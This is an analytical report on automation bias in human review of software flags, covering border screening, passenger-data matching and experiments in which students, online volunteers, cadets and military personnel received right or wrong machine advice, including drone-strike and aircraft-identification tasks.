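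Suppose the software flags a traveller because her phone number once appeared in an investigation file, possibly when it belonged to someone else. If the first officer's screen shows only an instruction to refer her, that officer has little choice but to do so. An officer in secondary inspection can ask how long she has had the number and look for other evidence. But the referral can bias that interview, because ordinary nervousness looks more suspicious in someone a computer has already singled out.

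Travellers who believe a mistake caused repeated delays can apply to the department's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. The program can correct records and issue a number to quote in future bookings, which helps airlines and officers distinguish people with similar names. Applicants are often not told what caused the stops, so many do not know whether the software or an officer was at fault.

Audits contain more data on activity than on accuracy. In *CBP Aims to Prevent High-Risk Travelers from Boarding U.S.-Bound Flights, but Needs to Evaluate Program Performance* (2017), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that officers stopped more than 22,000 high-risk air travellers before they departed for the United States in fiscal year 2015. It also found that the border agency had not fully evaluated whether the programmes used to stop them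 were effective. The total, now more than a decade old, includes people stopped because of invalid documents or other immigration problems, so it does not measure how many dangerous travellers the software found.

### Towers, drones and ships

Some surveillance towers along the US border with Mexico use radar to detect movement and then point a camera at it. Software classifies the object, for example as a person, vehicle or animal, and alerts Border Patrol agents to its location. An agent looks at the picture and decides whether to ignore the alert, keep watching or send a patrol. The patrol may find nobody, help someone in difficulty, or arrest a person who has crossed illegally.

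The agent can usually tell a person from a cow in a clear picture. It is much harder to tell from a camera several kilometres away whether that person is a smuggler, a migrant, a hiker or a rancher. A flag can therefore correctly detect a person who poses no threat. A patrol can find out who the person is by talking to them, but it takes time to arrive and is unavailable elsewhere while it responds.

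Alerts can arrive faster than staff can examine them properly, as in a busy targeting cell. Agents occupied with alerts may also stop watching the camera feeds without alerts, and so miss a group that the software failed to detect, perhaps because the group was moving slowly behind vegetation.

The department's inspector general estimated in *A Review of Remote Surveillance Technology Along U.S. Land Borders* (2005) that more than 90% of responses to alerts from older sensors were false alarms, caused by such things as animals, trains and local traffic. Only 2% of alerts on the south-western border led to an arrest. Those sensors detected vibration, metal or heat and long predated the AI towers, so the figures don't measure the towers' accuracy. But they show how often agents may drive out to a false alarm when they cannot check alerts from a desk.

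In *Border Patrol Is Deploying Surveillance Technologies but Needs to Improve Data Quality and Assess Effectiveness* (2017), the Government Accountability Office found that agents were inconsistent in recording whether surveillance equipment had helped them make an arrest. Even reliable records of this kind would count only successes, leaving out the people the equipment missed and the patrols sent out needlessly.

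At sea, many vessels broadcast their identity and position by radio. Software can flag a ship that stops transmitting, meets another ship far from port or leaves its expected route. An operator can compare the ship's track with radar or satellite images, call the crew, or ask for an aircraft or patrol boat. A signal may disappear because the crew is smuggling, but also because the aerial is broken, reception is poor or a fishing crew is hiding a good spot from competitors.

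Small boats carrying migrants usually broadcast nothing, so software that analyses ship broadcasts cannot find them. Frontex uses aircraft and drones that send live video to its headquarters in Warsaw, where staff decide whom to alert. An alert may lead to a rescue, or to an interception that returns the people on board to the country they were leaving. An operator who treats the boat only as a possible border violation may underestimate the danger to its passengers. Even when the boat poses no threat to anyone, its passengers can die if the operator dismisses the flag.

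### Five wrong flags in six

The best-known European error figure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which the judges cited in the passenger-data case. Human review found that at least five in six of the people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

A system with that record is a poor basis for action, because officers who stopped everyone it flagged would have stopped at least five people by mistake for each correct match. By the same figure, though, reviewers rejected most of its flags rather than simply approving them, as the more pessimistic accounts of automation bias might lead one to expect.

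The rejections may have been easy, however, since a different date of birth can be enough to rule out a mistaken name match. Flags based on a travel pattern or a blurred image have no equally simple check. The figure combines database matches with flags from preset criteria, so it cannot show how reviewers performed on the harder flags.

It also relies on the reviewers' own verdicts. If they examined 600 flags, confirmed 100 and rejected 500, the official result would be five wrong flags in six in each of the following cases.

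| What was true | Real matches confirmed | Wrong flags confirmed | Real matches rejected | True precision of the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers made no mistakes | 100 | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| Reviewers confirmed 40 wrong flags | 60 | 40 | 0 | 10% |
| Reviewers rejected 20 real matches | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20% |

In the second row, 40% of the people the unit reports to the police are reported by mistake, but the official figure is unchanged. Only a check independent of the first reviewer's verdict, such as an officer comparing passports at the gate, could distinguish the three cases.

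EDRi argued that the automated analysis was unfit for its purpose because its error rate was above 80%, and that the court should have set a minimum standard of precision. It also criticised the judges for ignoring confirmation bias, which can lead a reviewer to look for evidence that supports the automated flag. By contrast, the Commission, according to eucrim's *Commission*, pointed out that units passed only a small fraction of passengers' data to the police, and took this as a sign that the system did not burden honest travellers.

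The figure does not fully support either argument. One correct match in six would be far better than the 0.9% in the earlier worked example, but whether it is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong flag does and how well reviewers remove wrong flags. The Commission's small fraction can still contain many mistakes. Even when the reviewer clears a traveller, an official has examined her booking, and the court considered processing everyone's data a serious interference with privacy in itself.

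### What the German figures add

Germany publishes more recent counts. The two Bundestag answers cover all of 2024 and 2025 and state that staff reviewed every match. One case can include several matches for the same passenger and flight.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers covered, counting each trip | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from preset criteria | 6,831 | 4,615 |
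| Cases that reviewers passed on | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Share of cases passed on | 42% | 41% |
| Actions on alerts about people | 10,426 | 12,819 |
| Arrests among those actions | 1,525 | 1,556 |

Reviewers thus rejected about 59% of cases in 2025. If all their decisions were correct, the software wrongly flagged only about one passenger in 1,200, but most of its flags were wrong. Preset criteria produced fewer than 2% of the cases, so the overall rate mostly describes how well reviewers handled database matches.

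Reviewers forwarded a much smaller share of matches in 2019. *Passenger data at German police many matches but far fewer hits* reports 111,588 technical matches for that year and 1,960 confirmed hits, or 1.8%. The software may have improved since then, or the counts may cover different things. Most of the recent referrals concerned alerts on objects, a category that includes lost and stolen documents, and a document number is easier to match reliably than a name. More lenient reviewers would also raise the share. The published totals do not show which of these explanations accounts for the difference.

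The German unit had 100 staff by mid-2026. If all of them reviewed cases full-time, eight hours a day for 200 days a year, each case in 2025 would have had about 39 minutes of staff time, or about 19 minutes if they spent half their time on other work. These averages are illustrative, and some matches surely take seconds, but the averages compare well with the times calculated earlier for a busy targeting team. Cases grew by 15% between 2024 and 2025 while the share that reviewers passed on barely changed, so the totals show no sign that a heavier workload made reviewers pass flags on more readily.

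A confirmed match can still involve a harmless passenger. If a man reports his passport stolen, then finds it in a coat pocket and takes it on holiday, the software and the reviewer can both handle the alert correctly, and the police will meet a man who had only misplaced his passport. Germany passed on 76,204 alerts about objects in 2025 but has not evaluated what officers did about them, so nobody outside the police can tell how many led to a seized document, a criminal case or no further action.

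If the published totals use the same unit of counting, about 24,200 referrals in 2025 concerned people rather than objects. Officers found the passenger, confirmed the identity and took action in 12,819 cases, or roughly half. Some of the other passengers had probably booked a flight and never boarded it, which the members of parliament who asked for the figures describe as a common problem. Officers may have missed some. Others will have turned out to be the wrong person, and those are the reviewer's commission errors. The answer does not include the number of these errors, although an officer who checks a passport at the gate is well placed to record them.

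Missed threats are even harder to count. A wanted man who books under a false name may produce no match, which leaves the unit with no rejected case to count. Police and other agencies sometimes request a later search of the stored records for a particular suspect. They made 7,120 such requests to the German unit in 2025, and it found and supplied data in 4,580 cases. The unit could partly measure both kinds of miss by reporting how many of those passengers its software had failed to flag before the flight and how many its reviewers had dismissed. Someone would have to check each case, because not everyone under investigation is a threat and many become suspects only after they have travelled.

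The counts of action taken also omit important details. They include 458 refusals of entry but not how many of those people successfully challenged the decision, and 5,408 open checks but not how long they lasted or what officers found. An arrest counts as a result even if the police release the passenger the same evening because the warrant was out of date.

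## Experiments in which members of the public received machine advice

Border agencies and armed forces seldom know which of their confirmed flags were wrong, but experimenters know the right answer to every case. They can also give wrong advice on purpose and measure how often people follow it. Most participants in the following experiments were students or adults recruited online, with no training in reviewing flags.

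### Silent alarms and false prompts

Much of the early evidence comes from research on aircraft cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who flew a simple simulator with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Each student faced 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

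The aid gave no prompt for six events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these events, while students without it missed 3%. The aid also gave six false prompts, such as a prompt about a gauge problem when the gauge reading was normal. Students followed 65% of the false prompts. One student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, but the students on average put each figure at about 82%. They relied on it too much even though they underestimated its reliability. Those who agreed afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though some may have accepted that explanation because they had done badly.

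Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7, according to the NASA report. The abstract of the 1999 article states that students without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. The aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. If those rates held, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five. This calculation counts every error equally, which would make little sense for a weapon, where one false prompt can kill someone.

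In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, working in crews of two rather than alone did not reduce errors by a statistically significant amount. The second student had to help monitor the instruments and also solve multiplication problems.

Trained pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all shut down an engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

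### A drone simulation with random advice

The aids in those cockpit studies were usually right, but Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to a machine whose advice is worthless. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 university students and repeated it online with 423 American adults. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

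Each participant completed 12 rounds. In every round, eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One of the photographs then reappeared without its mark. The participant said whether it had shown enemies or civilians and rated their confidence in the answer. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed in half the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. Participants were not told during the task whether their answers were correct.

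| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about killing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identifications kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

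The fall in accuracy from 72.1% to 53.8% applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed with the student. Because students almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, their accuracy over all 12 rounds probably fell to about 63%.

The robot's physical presence and appearance made little difference. In the student experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projected one. Online, participants reversed 67.9% of identifications when a humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. The text-box result is more relevant to threat flags, which usually reach the reviewer as text or symbols on a screen.

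The mark disappeared before participants decided, and nothing else in the photograph distinguished enemies from civilians, so they could check the robot's advice only against a fading memory of the mark. An analyst who doubts a label on drone video can replay the video or look for another image. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend to model military targeting, and write that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures". The 58.3% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an analyst would accept a wrong flag.

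Switching could have been reasonable, since someone who believes that their own memory is right 72% of the time and the robot 80% of the time should switch whenever the two disagree. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, by 3.8 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, but they had very little reason to. The robot had described itself as able to process such images but fallible, and it had agreed with them in a single practice round. The experiment shows how much people will trust an untested machine when they are unsure of themselves. Skitka's students made a different mistake, since reliable gauges in front of them contradicted the aid.

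Students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Participants in both experiments were also less willing to change an initial judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to cause harm more than bad advice to refrain from it. But their participants gave an answer before they heard the advice, whereas a reviewer usually sees the flag first.

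There was no human adviser for comparison, so participants may have been yielding to a second opinion as much as to a machine.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn included human advisers in a much larger experiment, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The figures below are from the 2023 preprint.

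Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They began with five practice rounds, with feedback and no time limit, and on average got 2.65 right, barely better than guessing. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly or fully obscured aircraft. After most answers, they saw a suggested identification from a human analyst or an AI algorithm that was equally likely to be right or wrong. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. Respondents could then change their answer.

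Respondents switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it is not directly comparable to the much higher rate in the drone simulation. An adviser that is right at random half the time will disagree with any respondent in about half the rounds. If almost nobody switched after hearing agreement, respondents switched in about 46% of disagreements.

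The advice of a well-trained human persuaded respondents most often. When the adviser was still in training, respondents were more likely to follow an AI than a human. These differences were small and do not suggest that people defer to machines in general. Respondents who got every practice round right switched answers less often after AI advice (18%) than those who got none right (over 25%). Average scores were so close to chance that perfect practice scores must often have been luck, so this difference may reflect confidence more than skill.

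Horowitz and Kahn ran the study mainly to test their theory that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that beginners tend to overestimate their grasp of a subject. They expected reliance to start low, rise to a peak as knowledge increased, then fall and level off.

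To test the theory, the researchers combined each respondent's familiarity with AI, experience of using it and score on two quiz questions into an index from 0 to 1. Their statistical model predicts that a respondent at the bottom of the index will switch after AI advice 20% of the time. This rate peaks at 25% further up the index, then falls to 16% at the top.

The evidence for the rise is better than the evidence for the fall. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, and only 25 people out of 9,016 got full marks on both quiz questions. For a respondent with index score x, the published coefficients give the following change in the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the odds), compared with someone who scores zero:

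change in log-odds = 1.289x − 1.547x²

This curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, well above most of the sample's scores. It falls to 16% only at a score of 1. The highest score in the preprint's summary table is 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%, so the 16% seems to be a projection beyond the data. A formula of this shape also cannot level off, so it cannot test that part of the theory. The bend in the curve is statistically significant, but the model predicts individual decisions poorly (its pseudo-R², a measure of fit, is 0.007). The results support a modest peak in reliance among people with some background in AI, but they are weak evidence about experts.

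Switching is also an imperfect measure of over-reliance, because half of the advice was right and a respondent who took it could be correcting a mistake. An appendix separates switches that corrected a mistake from those that introduced one. Among respondents who had done badly during practice, about half of the switches made by those with the least AI background replaced a wrong answer with a right one, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that knowledge of AI may help people choose which advice to accept, though few respondents had an extensive AI background.

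Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public are reasonable stand-ins for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft in practice. Kahn and colleagues later examined this assumption by giving the task to West Point cadets.

### Real and artificial faces

In the drone and aircraft experiments, people gave an answer before they received advice. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the advice appeared beside the evidence from the start, as a flag does on a reviewer's screen. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the work. The 295 online participants judged whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or a computer-generated image. Half received advice labelled as human, and half received advice labelled as AI. In both groups, the advice was right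 for 40 faces and wrong for 40.

Participants' answers matched the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, following it more when it was useful. But people who ignored the guidance would also match it more often when it was right, because they can tell some of the faces apart. Participants in an earlier study, who had no guidance, were right 67% of the time. At that rate, they would match the guidance on about 26.8 faces when it was right and 13.2 when it was wrong.

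The guidance therefore seems to have changed about four answers in each set of 40. Correct guidance fixed about 27% of the answers that people would otherwise have got wrong, and wrong guidance changed about 15% of otherwise right answers to wrong ones. This difference would suggest that people used some judgement about when to follow the guidance, but it depends on the accuracy assumed for people working without it. The average accuracy that Pearson and colleagues list for the faces they chose is 71%. With that baseline, the figures become about 16% and 20%, so the evidence of judgement disappears. A control group that saw the same faces without guidance in the same experiment could have established the correct baseline.

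On either baseline, wrong advice swayed people much less than it did in the drone simulation. One likely reason is that they could examine the face while they decided. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the robot's spoken objections, so the gap cannot be attributed to visible evidence alone.

Participants agreed with the AI guidance on an average of 48.4 of the 80 faces and with the human guidance on 46.9, which was not a significant difference. Their own accounts of how much they relied on the guidance were not very informative. Those who said they had always used it agreed with it on an average of only 49.7 faces, though always following it would have meant agreeing on all 80.

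Attitudes to AI seemed to matter among participants who received AI guidance. Those with less negative views of AI did worse at the task, a pattern that did not appear among participants who received human guidance. Each one-point move towards less negative views on a five-point scale was associated with a drop of 0.19 in d′, a measure of how well someone tells two categories apart, where 0 means not at all and 3 is close to perfect. The AI group's average d′ was 0.87. For someone at that average with no leaning towards either answer, the drop would reduce accuracy from roughly 67% to 63%.

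Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI advice may bias people in a way that human advice does not, but the experiment gives only limited support for this. They analysed the two groups separately, and an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in the other even when its true size differs little between them. A second set of questions, on positive attitudes to AI, showed no effect. The experiment also did not assign people their attitudes, so those who liked AI may have differed in other ways that made them worse at judging faces.

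### When over-reliance grows

Reviews of the wider research help explain why the results differ so much. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, examined 35 studies with 19,774 participants and summarised earlier reviews. A system's accuracy, the user's workload and the difficulty of checking the output all affect how much people over-rely on the system.

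The more often a system has been right, the more people trust it and the less they check it. Kahn and colleagues give the everyday example of Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. It performed so well that he became absorbed in emails and calls and missed his exits.

A more accurate tool can be safer even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a tool produces 100 wrong flags a month and its reviewer confirms 40 of them. An improved version produces 20, and the reviewer, who now trusts it more, confirms 15. The share of errors caught falls from 60% to 25%, but far fewer wrong flags lead to action. The danger comes when conditions change, for instance when an enemy adopts new camouflage, and the tool again produces 100 wrong flags a month while the reviewer still confirms three-quarters of them.

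According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, people become complacent about checking automation when manual tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not prevent it. Skitka's students were also steering continuously, which may explain why they followed so many false prompts even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Romeo and Conti report that over-reliance also occurs when people have a single task, if that task is mentally demanding enough.

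An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, summarised by Romeo and Conti, found that people are more likely to trust a system too much when it is harder to verify that it is working correctly. The drone simulation was an extreme case, because verification was impossible. Summaries written by language models may also be hard to check. The experiment in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* raises the possibility that a fluent explanation makes advice more credible even when the reasoning behind it is weak. A reviewer who reads a coherent account of why a truck is a launcher may feel that someone has already checked it.

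A harder task can also reduce reliance. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two opposing effects of difficulty. People who find a task difficult may rely on the machine even when they would do better alone. But the machine also makes more mistakes on difficult cases, and people who notice them may start to ignore its advice. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether people find out about the mistakes. A patrol that drives out to an alert and finds a cow sees the error directly, while an analyst who never hears that a strike hit the wrong target has no reason to trust the software less.

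## Experiments with soldiers and officer cadets

Military participants have so far followed machine advice less readily than most of the students and online volunteers in the earlier experiments. American cadets accepted wrong AI advice less than half as often as young civilians doing the same task. Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when a machine supplied the intelligence, and Australian trainee officers seemed to ignore software labels. But people who distrust a machine may still be bad at spotting its errors, and none of these experiments resembled a working shift.

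### West Point cadets and the aircraft task

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft-identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 respondents to Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants again answered before and after seeing advice that was equally likely to be right or wrong. The researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where participants could identify the aircraft by comparing its visible features with a guide.

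| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as "algorithm aversion" | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The figures in the last row are about twice as high because they come from a statistical model limited to rounds with wrong advice. They are the better guide to how often a wrong flag would mislead someone. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

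Even the higher figures include rounds in which the AI repeated a mistake the participant had already made, so the participant had no right answer to change. Cadets were right 77% of the time in the practice rounds. If they did as well before receiving advice in the test, they had a right answer about 199 times when the AI gave wrong advice, and they changed it 20 times, or 10%. The same calculation for the public, who scored 52% in practice, gives about 35%. Cadets may have done worse in the test because it had a time limit and the practice did not. But if only 65% of their first answers were right, their figure would still be 12%.

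The aversion figures are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as rejecting correct advice, but they count advice as followed only if the participant switched to match it. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed therefore appears to count as averse. The totals support this reading. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and 44% of all rounds had AI advice, which gives about 519 easier rounds with advice. The researchers analysed 516, so they cannot have left out the many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

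Because half the advice was correct, this measure cannot go much above 50%, and any group that seldom changes its answers will score close to that. Excluding people who probably already agreed with the advice gives a different result. Cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds and would already have been right in 199 of them, leaving 59 mistakes for the AI to correct. They seem to have accepted the correction about half the time, compared with about a fifth of the time for the public. A slightly different split between right and wrong advice would change these estimates considerably, so they do not establish that cadets were better at accepting good advice. The published figures, though nearly identical, are also not enough to conclude that the two groups were equally averse.

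The same coding can hide mistakes. A participant who misidentified an aircraft, got the same wrong answer from the AI and kept it appears to count as having correctly rejected wrong advice. This case is serious for reviewers of threat flags, because they may well misidentify the same objects as the software.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets were also much better at the task, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves have little need of advice. The public's practice score was so close to chance that some respondents may not have been trying very hard.

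The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the difference. It also adjusts for each person's background in AI, which had no detectable effect on whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets' advantage may therefore have come from something other than their knowledge of AI, such as greater effort or a habit of sticking to a judgement.

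The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem. The public answered in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that most people still know little about AI. But by 2025 a student might have spent two years finding mistakes in a chatbot's answers, and might have learned to doubt AI that way rather than at West Point. The cadets were less inclined than the public to think AI more accurate than people. They were also 72% male, compared with 43% of the public sample, and they were volunteers. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part.

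Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested than when it said testing was still under way. It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in a real unit it would usually make sense to rely more on a tested system. In the experiment, however, advisers were wrong half the time under either description, so the description didn't help cadets judge whether the advice was right.

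Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), went further than the evidence, because the researchers did not train anyone. To test the effect of training, they would have had to train some cadets and not others. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' education was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

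### Approving strikes in Israel

In *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) studied a decision closer to the end of the targeting cycle. They built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Under the design in the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants in simulated scenarios would assess intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts.

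*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers rather than AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. He cautions that this is one study with clear limitations, but objects that legal scholars often assume, without evidence, that humans will defer to targeting software.

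The experiment is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a wrong flag. Suppose a machine recommends 100 strikes, of which 80 are on real military targets and 20 are mistakes. Officers approve 60, but would have approved 75 if the same recommendations had come from a human analyst. The table shows three ways they could arrive at 60.

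| How officers reject recommendations | Correct ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Share of approved strikes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject right and wrong ones equally often | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Spot most of the mistakes | 58 | 2 | 97% |
| Find the mistakes more convincing | 42 | 18 | 70% |

An experiment that compared only approval rates would show the same distrust of the machine in every row. In the first row, the officers' caution reduces the number of wrong strikes, but the strikes they approve are no more accurate than the machine's original list. To tell the rows apart, researchers have to include recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many the officers approve. Shereshevsky's summary compares approval by source but does not include the number of errors caught.

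Comparing officers' trust in a machine with their trust in an analyst also does not show how much trust either deserves. Officers could trust the machine less and still trust both too much. A preference for the analyst does not prove algorithm aversion either, because an officer who does not know how often either source is wrong could reasonably want more evidence from an unfamiliar machine before approving a strike likely to kill civilians.

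The effect of extra detail is similarly ambiguous. According to the abstract, explanatory features encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations", and a reviewer who can see the underlying intelligence has something to check. But detail can also make a recommendation more persuasive whether or not it is correct. If it raised approval of right and wrong recommendations alike, it would remove the gap between sources and let more mistakes through. Detail would be useful if it led reviewers to approve more correct recommendations without approving more wrong ones.

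In a working headquarters, the approving officer may not know that a target began as a machine's flag, because once an analyst confirms the software's label, the target can be presented as the analyst's judgement. An officer who distrusts machines but trusts analysts would then be less cautious, even if the analyst had barely looked. This might help reconcile the Israeli result with reports that reviewers in Gaza approved some recommendations in as little as 20 seconds. People may also answer more cautiously in a study than they would during a war.

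### Shoot or hold fire

An Australian experiment did include deliberate errors. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to play a gunner operating a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each, someone appeared carrying a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee could click to shoot or let the clip run out. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

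To imitate software that recognises objects, the researchers put correct labels on a third of the clips and wrong labels on another third, and left the rest unlabelled. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a fuller account of the same research by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, explains that the first 54 trainees watched clear video. When the labels made no difference, the researchers suspected that the clips were too easy to judge by eye, so they showed darker, blurrier versions to another 27 trainees. Again, the labels had no statistically significant effect.

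Across both groups, trainees made the right decision in about 76% of clips with correct labels, 75% with wrong labels and 74% with none. These figures combine the rates Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues give for each group. They say those rates cover only one of the two series of clips, but the averages match their totals for both series.

With so few trainees, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference between correct and wrong labels runs from about 6 percentage points in favour of the wrong labels to 8 in favour of the correct ones. Wrong labels could therefore have changed one decision in 20 undetected, but the interval rules out an effect as large as the one in the drone simulation.

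The trainees' own visual judgment was not always reliable. In one series of clips, the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera, and many trainees shot the person holding it. For a person in military clothing with a wrong label in clear video, the researchers' statistical model predicts that trainees would decide correctly 94% of the time if the object was a rifle, but only 32% if it was the camera. In blurred video, the figure for the camera falls to about 20%. A correct label raises the clear-video figure for the camera only from 32% to 35%. However, the model assumes that labels have the same effect for rifles and cameras, so it could miss a benefit specific to the camera.

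Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues interpret some of their results as a reluctance to shoot. They report that trainees watching clear video were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. The first figure is hard to reconcile with how many trainees shot someone who was holding a camera. The percentages make more sense if they mean that 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were right. If so, nearly a third of the shots in the clear clips were at someone who posed no threat.

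These trainees had good reason to disregard the labels. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and half of the labels they saw were. Many said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the warning may have led some to ignore the labels entirely, and that people may also feel more comfortable relying on what they can see. Ignoring a label that is wrong half the time does no harm on average, but ignoring one that is right 95% of the time could mean shooting a photographer whom the software had correctly identified.

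The trainees' accounts do not quite match their decisions. For the blurred clips, they said that wrong labels had worsened their decision in 45% of cases and that correct labels had improved it in 38%. Yet their accuracy was about the same with either kind of label. They may have felt confused when a label contradicted their own judgement, but followed that judgement anyway.

### What senior officers say they would trust

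Surveys of senior officers measure their attitudes, which can affect what systems a military buys and how it supervises them. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers were asked to imagine a large war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer read nine descriptions of the technology, with randomly varied features such as precision, autonomy and the number of civilians killed, and rated their trust in it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

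| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, but an adversary's use of AI made no clear difference. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. Lushenko says the results agree with an earlier survey of cadets that he conducted with Robert Sparrow, in which respondents also opposed leaving decisions entirely to machines.

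These officers did not have to judge whether any particular output was right. The descriptions told them how many civilians died and how much the technology contributed to the mission, which a reviewer cannot know before a strike. Their answers show that they want accurate systems under human control, but not how carefully they would check such a system. Greater trust in a precise system might lead them to check it less.

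### Why the results differ from those with the public

The experiments differed in much more than their participants. The table compares two earlier experiments on students with the two military experiments that included wrong advice.

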